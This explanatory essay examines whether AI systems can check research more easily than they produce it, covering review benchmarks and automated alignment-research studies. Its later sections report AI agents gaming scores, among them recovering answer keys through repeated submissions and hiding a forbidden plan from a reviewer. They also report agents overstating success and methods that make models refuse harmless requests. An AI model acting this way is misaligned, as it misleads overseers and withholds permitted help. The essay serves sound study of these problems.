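Several reviewers together find more errors than one does, but they still miss some. Suppose each reviewer has a 29 percent chance of finding any given error, as in Schroter's first paper, and that they work independently. Four reviewers would then find about 74 percent of the errors, or between six and seven of the nine major errors. The chance that at least one goes undetected would still be 93 percent. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find, so four reviewers would probably find fewer.

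At this detection rate, four reviewers would find enough to reject a paper with nine major errors, because a single confirmed error may be reason to reject it. Finding no major errors is much weaker evidence that a paper has none, because the four reviewers would miss a single major error about a quarter of the time. The studies also tested medical reviewers, who may differ from machine-learning reviewers, and took place long before AI could help with the reading.

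Tests of AI reviewers show how many false alarms they raise as well as how many errors they find. For a 2025 benchmark called FLAWS, Sarina Xi and colleagues used AI to insert errors into published papers, creating 713 test cases, each with one error that undermined a main claim of the paper. Each model could list ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in its list 39 percent of the time. At least nine of its ten suggestions were something else, though some may have been real faults in the original paper.

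Guijin Son and colleagues built SPOT, another 2025 benchmark, from real errors. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 found 21 percent of these errors, and only 6 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91. If a person needs an hour to check each reported error, finding one of the 91 takes about 16 hours.

Christiano's proposal that AI systems look for flaws and people confirm them depends on the number of false alarms per real flaw, because a reviewer who has to dismiss fifteen false alarms to find one real flaw may save little time. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and newer ones probably find more errors, so these results are more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging what current models can do.

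An AI reviewer can also find real faults without being able to tell a good paper from a bad one. For example, it might reject every paper. Kirgis and colleagues could not rule this out for the AI reviewer in their experiment. Kong and colleagues instead describe automated reviews that read well but are too lenient or that an author can manipulate.

### Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it

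People who run research programmes must choose between ideas before there are results to check. This task is fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and competent experts may disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do it by comparing their choices with those of experienced AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to find attacks on a model that existing tests had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals for their assigned questions from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

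Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. The percentages were:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
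| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Experienced researchers agreed on 53 percent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68 percent when the researchers talked to each other and Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence, but discussion alone did not raise it. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons met both conditions. On the rest, more than four-fifths of the total, the researchers agreed no more often than they would by chance.

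The benchmark uses an even more selective set of proposal pairs. Besides strong confidence, it required one researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. The two proposals in a pair could address different questions. This left 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 percent.

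Researchers agreed 77 percent of the time on proposals that one of them had found very different in quality, so this figure shouldn't be used to estimate how well they judge proposals in general. Selecting such clear cases makes sense for a test of AI models, because a test with random labels would measure nothing.

Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77 percent then implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time, and agreement of 53 percent implies about 62 percent, so even the low initial agreement is compatible with some skill. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques work, they can agree 77 percent of the time and be wrong more often than right.

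The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 37 percent of cases, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or ambiguous, or did not know about earlier work. More careful reading could fix most of these. In another 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle these disagreements, but someone would have to carry out the proposal first. In 21 percent, they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which no experiment can settle. The remaining cases had other causes.

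The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The human-written proposals that Claude used as models described four-month projects. The low agreement suggests that ten minutes is usually not enough to judge a proposal. If it were, checking would have an enormous advantage over producing. Nobody has shown how much agreement would rise if researchers spent a day on each proposal.

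### How the models did

Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels most often, at 60 percent. The other 18 models scored between about 41 percent and just under 60 percent, which is within the range that guessing would produce.

Even the 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would match at least 55 of them, or 60 percent, about one time in 26. If 19 models guessed independently, there is about an even chance that at least one would do this well. But there is some evidence that Fable's score was not just luck, because it rose with more reasoning effort, from 48 to 60 percent in this test and from 46 to 58 percent in a harder version where the model scored one proposal at a time.

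Fable matched 69 percent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A score that far below one half suggests that the model was consistently using the wrong criterion. Judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

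Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at carrying out tasks does not seem to make a model agree with these researchers about proposals. But the test is too small to rank the models reliably.

The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, since the researchers could talk to each other before settling on their scores and the models could not. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures only agreement with expert opinion. A model that judged research better than all ten researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with their labels. The results show that a manager could not yet replace these researchers' opinions with a model's and expect similar choices, but they don't show whose choices would have led to better research.

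### When there is an outcome

Some tests compare reviewers' judgements of ideas with experimental results. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of methods from AI papers and asked which had scored higher in the published experiments. On a set of language-processing papers, human experts chose correctly 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 also did no better than guessing on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

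The team trained a model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 77 percent of the time on the full set, 64 percent on the language-processing papers, and 64 percent on unpublished ideas. This fits Wei's law, since the published scores gave the team something to train on. TASTE's labels also agree with other researchers 77 percent of the time, but that figure measures agreement between experts rather than accuracy in predicting results. Experts who agree about a proposal may still be no better than chance at predicting whether it will work.

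Both methods in each pair came from published papers, so the pairs probably didn't include obvious failures. Experts might do much better at identifying hopeless ideas, as the NeurIPS reviewers did with poor papers.

Reviewers' opinions of an idea can also change once someone has carried it out. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or an AI model. When reviewers read the finished projects, scores for the AI-generated ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, which eliminated the AI ideas' earlier lead.

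Reviewers in this experiment still gave opinions, but they could base them on experimental results. Getting those results took more than 4,300 hours of work for only a few dozen proposals, which explains why tests that include such results are rare.

SoundnessBench, a test with 1,099 research proposals, found that models tend to be over-optimistic about whether proposals are sound. Suppose one proposal in five is sound, and a model approves all of these and half of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it approves 20 sound ones and 40 unsound ones. The model has still filtered out the other 40 unsound proposals at almost no cost, but someone who funded all 60 equally would spend two-thirds of the research budget on unsound ones.

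Citations are an easier outcome to measure. Baig and colleagues mention tests that judge research taste by how many citations papers gather, or how quickly. In one such test, leading models from late 2025 did poorly at ranking 38 reinforcement learning papers by how fast other researchers had cited them. Citations are weak evidence of whether a claim is true, because a paper can collect them for being useful, for covering a fashionable topic or for containing errors that many people want to correct.

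### Checking and producing inside one model

Researchers have also compared checking and producing within a single AI model, by testing whether the answer it picks from several of its own is better than its usual answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as V − G, where G is the average quality of one answer and V is the average quality of the answer the model picks from N it has written.

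Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. If it writes eight answers and always picks a correct one when there is one, its accuracy rises to 83 percent. If it picks at random, its accuracy stays at 20 percent, so the gap between its accuracy after picking and its accuracy on a single answer is zero. If it tends to pick a particular wrong answer, its accuracy can fall below 20 percent, which makes the gap negative.

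Motwani and colleagues had the model compare every pair of answers, which means 28 comparisons for eight answers, and each comparison requires reading two of them. The gap measures how much quality the model gains from this extra work, so a positive gap does not show that checking takes less work than producing.

When a small model chose among its own short stories, the chosen story was usually better than a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better, so this result shows only that the small models' choices partly matched GPT-5.2's.

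Motwani and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter model's own comparisons as a training signal. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time, so the gain was not limited to GPT-5.2's judgments. When the researchers trained with one fixed list of criteria for judging stories, the training score kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving. Adding a new criterion every 100 steps kept them improving for more than 1,000 steps.

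For facts, the gap between checking and producing depends on how often the model has seen them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to check whether a given answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. With more training, they usually became reliable at both and the gap closed. It opened again when the models learned unrelated facts, because they forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

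The same experiments came close to showing the reverse, with models better at producing answers than at checking them. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. On questions that compared the new answer with the old, such a model would produce the right answer nearly every time but check no better than someone guessing.

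The training data never stated that the old answer was wrong. Research literature often leaves this out too, since a paper with a better result may not mention every earlier claim it overturns. A model trained on both the earlier claim and the newer result could give the current view when asked an open question, yet approve a report that relies on the outdated one.

Checking can be no easier than producing when models review their own reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential finding that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying. It also describes a study in which nine models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in conveying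 the original meaning. The survey reports that self-correction works better when there are explicit requirements to check, and that nearly all recent systems get feedback from outside the model, for example by running code.

TASTE gives rough evidence on whether research proposals are easier to check than to produce. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 proposals for each question, and the researchers saw only those that survived several rounds of selection, most of them done by the same model. When Opus 4.6 chose between pairs of these survivors, its choices matched the researchers' labels no better than chance. The earlier rounds may still have helped, because removing the weakest proposals made the remaining choices harder. But more rounds of the same kind would probably not have produced proposals that the researchers liked better.

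## Evidence from automated alignment research

The researchers in TASTE often disagreed about proposals for alignment research, but the NeurIPS committees also often disagreed about the papers they reviewed, few of which were about alignment. Whether alignment claims are harder to check than capabilities claims depends on which claims one compares.

### Three ways to judge research

In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three classes according to how people judge it:

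- In "number go up" work, people judge a result by a precise measurement, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet.
- In work like ordinary science, people run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and run more experiments to test the competing explanations.
- In conceptual work, people can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will settle the matter by the time they need an answer. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the future.

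He thinks people judge ordinary science fairly well because they can test their opinions against experiments and mathematics. He trusts their judgement of conceptual work much less, since disagreements there are widespread and can last a very long time.

Both alignment and capabilities research contain claims of every class:

| How people judge the claim | Alignment claim | Capabilities claim |
|---|---|---|
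| By a number | This training method halves the rate of lying on a certain test | This training method reaches the same test score with half the computation |
| Like ordinary science | The model agrees with users because people gave agreeable answers higher ratings | The model does better with longer answers because it corrects its own mistakes |
| By thinking and arguing | Tests on today's models can show whether far more capable models will be safe | Today's training methods are enough to build AI that can do any job |

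The claims about causes take more work to check than the claims about training methods, because the same scores may fit several explanations. To test whether ratings made a model agreeable, for example, researchers can collect new ratings from people who don't know the user's opinion, retrain the model and see whether it still gives in to users. They can't yet run such an experiment for the claims about far more capable models or about AI that can do any job.

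A claim can become easier to check over time. Carlsmith counts the original proposal for AI safety via debate as conceptual work, but researchers can now test some ideas of this kind on real models. He worries most about the conceptual alignment work that people will have to judge before such tests exist.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (early 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an alignment problem whose solutions could be scored numerically: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to train an AI system more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

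The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If w is 60 percent, s is 75 percent and c is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and worked a combined 800 hours, more than two people have in a week.

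The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On a programming task, where the model had to predict whether code was correct, agents ran the code instead.

The agents also extracted correct answers from the server that scored them. The server returned only a score, the PGR, but an agent could change one prediction and submit again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. With enough submissions, anyone could recover the whole answer key this way without learning anything about the task. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

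None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. But the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on harder questions from the same subject, so those questions had not exposed them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

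They did this with the two best methods from the chat task. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on programming. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using a different set of chat data. The model's score rose by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that their way of getting the model's opinion was too crude, but they also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

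Capabilities research has the same difficulty, as with the new optimisers whose advantages shrank on larger models.

Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This is direct evidence that checking alignment research takes less time than producing it, although they don't give the hours. They expect agents rewarded only for their scores to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

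### Ten measured failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems and several tests for each. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page the model reads).

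For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with between about two and seven billion parameters. They repeated these steps:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
2. Other AI systems read the code to confirm that it matched the paper, used no test data and did not copy answers from a stronger model.
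3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program tested the model and posted the score where all five agents could see it.

The agents knew the names of most of the tests but never saw the questions. For each test, the program calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. Raising a score from 40 to 70 percent, for example, closed half the gap. The program then combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent.

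The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. A person could confirm one of these results by retraining the small model, which takes half an hour. The agents trained roughly 150 models to find each method, so checking would take less than a hundredth of the training time. These alignment results are therefore much easier to check than to produce, as are results in the NanoGPT speedrun.

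The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the people could not see a score and try again, so the comparison mostly shows the value of trying many methods. The best of about 150 scores is also probably partly due to luck. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the results.

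### Which gains survived new tests

If luck or overfitting explained the agents' scores, their methods should fail on tests they had not used. The researchers hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. Some hidden tests were close to the visible ones, such as new games from the same collection of text adventures. Others were quite different. For example, the agents working on prompt injection did not know that their model would face a test that required it to use software tools. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

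Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Models trained with the agents' methods behaved better than untrained ones for almost every problem and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods but had not used Petri to choose anything.

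A high score on the visible tests did not always mean better behaviour. For two problems, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower ratings are better:

| | Untrained model | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all of the improvement. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one, and the bottom method made the model worse, even though the model had improved on every visible test. Four methods per problem are too few to show whether improvement stops at the middle of the ranking or only slows. But the visible scores were clearly better for separating poor methods from decent ones than for finding the best.

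The gains might not have carried over to other benchmarks at all if the agents had worked on only one. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

The same thing happened with jailbreaks, where three teams each worked on a different benchmark and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In the worst case, the model agreed to only 6 percent of harmless requests. The researchers caught these methods with a separate test because they had anticipated the problem.

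### What the scores leave out

The agents had to reduce each failure without damaging the model's other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". But an appendix to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

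These methods passed because the test used only 200 prompts and could reliably detect only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the smaller falls could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain by chance. The researchers accept that the rule prevents a collapse in abilities but doesn't prove that they are unchanged. A reader can discover this without rerunning anything, but only by reading the appendix.

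Cheating was less common than in the weak-to-strong study. An AI monitor read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other cases included building training data that imitated the tests and disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, so the monitor may miss much more cheating by a model that tries to hide it.

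Chen and colleagues list several other things that the scores leave out:

- The tests only approximate how a model behaves after release.
- Some failures are too new for anyone to have written a test, or too rare for a test with about 200 questions to detect.
- Nobody checked whether the improvements last if a developer later trains the model heavily on other tasks.
- Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

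They think the last problem could make alignment research slower than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

In a further experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The early version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released model closed 72 percent.

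This is closer to what a developer would want from automated alignment research. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's training also had to prepare the model for much more than these ten problems. The result shows that an agent can quickly raise a chosen alignment score on a leading model, but it is weak evidence that the agent's version would be nearly as safe to release as Anthropic's.

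### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that success on measured failures will carry over to the rest of alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer using AI agents to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goal. They assume that these agents are not scheming themselves.

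If those agents fail to find a way to align the next system, the developer will know and can stop. The authors worry more that the research will look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices, leading the developer to release a dangerous system it believes is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree about the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people can see whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think one example is deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about a much more capable one.

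In the August study, people did most of the fuzzy work. They chose the ten failures, inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark, and decided what would count as cheating. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do well once people have made these choices, but not whether agents could make them, or whether people could tell if agents made them badly.

Training can make an agent's remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 200 errors, half of which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time and half only 10 percent of the time. The reviewers find 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, and training removes exactly those. Of the 100 errors that remain, 90 are of the kind reviewers usually miss, so another review of the same quality will find only 18. The number of errors found falls from 100 to 18, although the true number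 has only halved.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers are not used to looking for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check file names. Models can also detect much subtler clues about who wrote a text, which a reviewer might miss even when looking for them.

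There is already evidence that agents misreport difficult work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their results and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent. Epoch AI found that agents similarly overstated results in their reports on capabilities experiments, so the problem is not specific to alignment research.

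These errors, like the tricks in the weak-to-strong study, show that agents make many mistakes and that researchers often fail to predict which ones. But people caught all of them, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes escape notice.

### Five studies and one assumption

Even if reviewers judge every study correctly, they can reach the wrong conclusion when they combine the studies. Bowkis and colleagues call this the problem of correlated evidence.

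Suppose five studies each conclude that a model is safe, each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and one correct study would be enough to establish safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that all five studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that they have no other weaknesses. Each study still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But if one is wrong they all are, so the probability that all five are wrong is also 10 percent. Someone who treated them as independent would underestimate that probability by a factor of 10,000.

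This can happen even if the studies overlap only partly. If the shared assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, and the rest of each study's risk of error comes from separate flaws, the probability that all five are wrong is still about 5 percent.

Correlated errors can also make a conclusion more likely to be right. Suppose each of the five studies has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and rules out a different danger, so the model is safe only if all five are right. The probability that at least one is wrong is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) if their errors are independent, but only 10 percent if the errors all come from the single shared assumption. Shared errors are most misleading when people rely on each study to make up for mistakes in the others.

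Reviewers who don't know how the errors in the five studies are related can be sure only that the probability of all five being wrong is at most 10 percent, the same limit as for one study. If someone identifies the assumption the studies share, a single experiment may be enough to test it for all five, but the assumption may not be written down anywhere.

Human scientists share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Many agents may be copies of one model, with the same training data and blind spots. Agents can also produce too many studies for anyone to work out how the studies all depend on one another. A developer could ask an agent to select the few most important studies, but would then have to trust its selection.

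The August study has some of this overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and looked for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the Petri conversations and judged them. If both models misclassify deception in the same way, several of the checks could miss the same behaviour. Some of the benchmarks are more independent because they use fixed scoring rules instead of an AI judge.

### Whether checking will improve

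Carlsmith accepts that alignment research contains fuzzy tasks, but replies that capabilities research does too. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. An AI system asked for a plan to build more capable AI might tell its users what they want to hear, and the plan would then fail. Poor checking should therefore slow capabilities research as well.

This reply is strongest for work that resembles ordinary science. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that a capabilities researcher who backs a bad idea will eventually see it in the benchmark scores, but nobody can directly test whether a superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe without risking one. Capabilities researchers can tolerate poor judgement for longer because later results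 will correct some of it.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to improve checking. A company that sells AI for drug research needs to know when the AI's conclusions are wrong, and a customer who pays for working code doesn't want a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Methods developed for these purposes should help people check alignment experiments too.

He sees limits to this. Mistakes in other fields may matter less, so companies may settle for checks that are too weak for alignment. Developers might also automate capabilities research well before biology or physics, and then the better checking methods would arrive too late. There is also less commercial demand for judging conceptual work, such as an argument that a safety plan will still work for systems much more capable than today's.

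Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that checkable alignment work can improve the tools for checking the rest. Agents that are good at experiments could run many tests of debate, of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and of ways to predict how a model will behave in new situations. He calls the last approach process-focused evaluation because it involves assessing whether the researcher can be trusted, as well as examining the finished research. People often evaluate colleagues this way, and it is most useful when the research itself is hard to judge.

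He also asks only that the agents do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people would not need to judge work far beyond their own ability. The experts could then use the agents to help with harder problems.

Wen and colleagues' problem was meant to be a step in this direction. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. The agents' PGR of 0.97 shows they can search for such methods effectively, but the failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 means they have not yet found one developers can rely on.

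Bowkis and colleagues object that even a promising method would be hard to confirm. Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. If people can't tell whether an agent has judged a fuzzy task well, they can't measure whether a training method has improved its judgement. They can only test the method on other tasks and hope it also works on the fuzzy ones.

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike describes a gradual transition to automated research. During 2025, Claude went from writing little of his Anthropic team's research code to writing almost all of it, and it took over most of the reading of transcripts of models' behaviour. He thinks developers can adjust their safeguards as they go because each step is small, but he says that fuzzy tasks, such as those that need research taste, could hold the work back. Most models scored near chance on TASTE, which suggests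 that this was still a problem later in 2026.

A gradual transition helps most with errors that people eventually notice. If people continue to review the important results, they may see that agents keep making the same mistake and change the agents' instructions. It gives less protection against errors that people don't notice, because each new system may inherit them from the last.

The two experiments give Carlsmith good support on alignment work scored by a number. They support him less on work that resembles ordinary science, since the agents had to raise scores but not explain why their methods worked. Neither experiment tests conceptual work. The experiments also can't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because an error that fooled the agents, monitors and researchers would not appear in the published results.

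Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could reveal such errors. Researchers could choose questions that experts can answer reliably but non-experts can't, then measure how much AI help improves the non-experts' judgement. They could also tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and count how many a second team finds with AI assistance. That would show how often the team misses errors, at least of the kinds that were planted.
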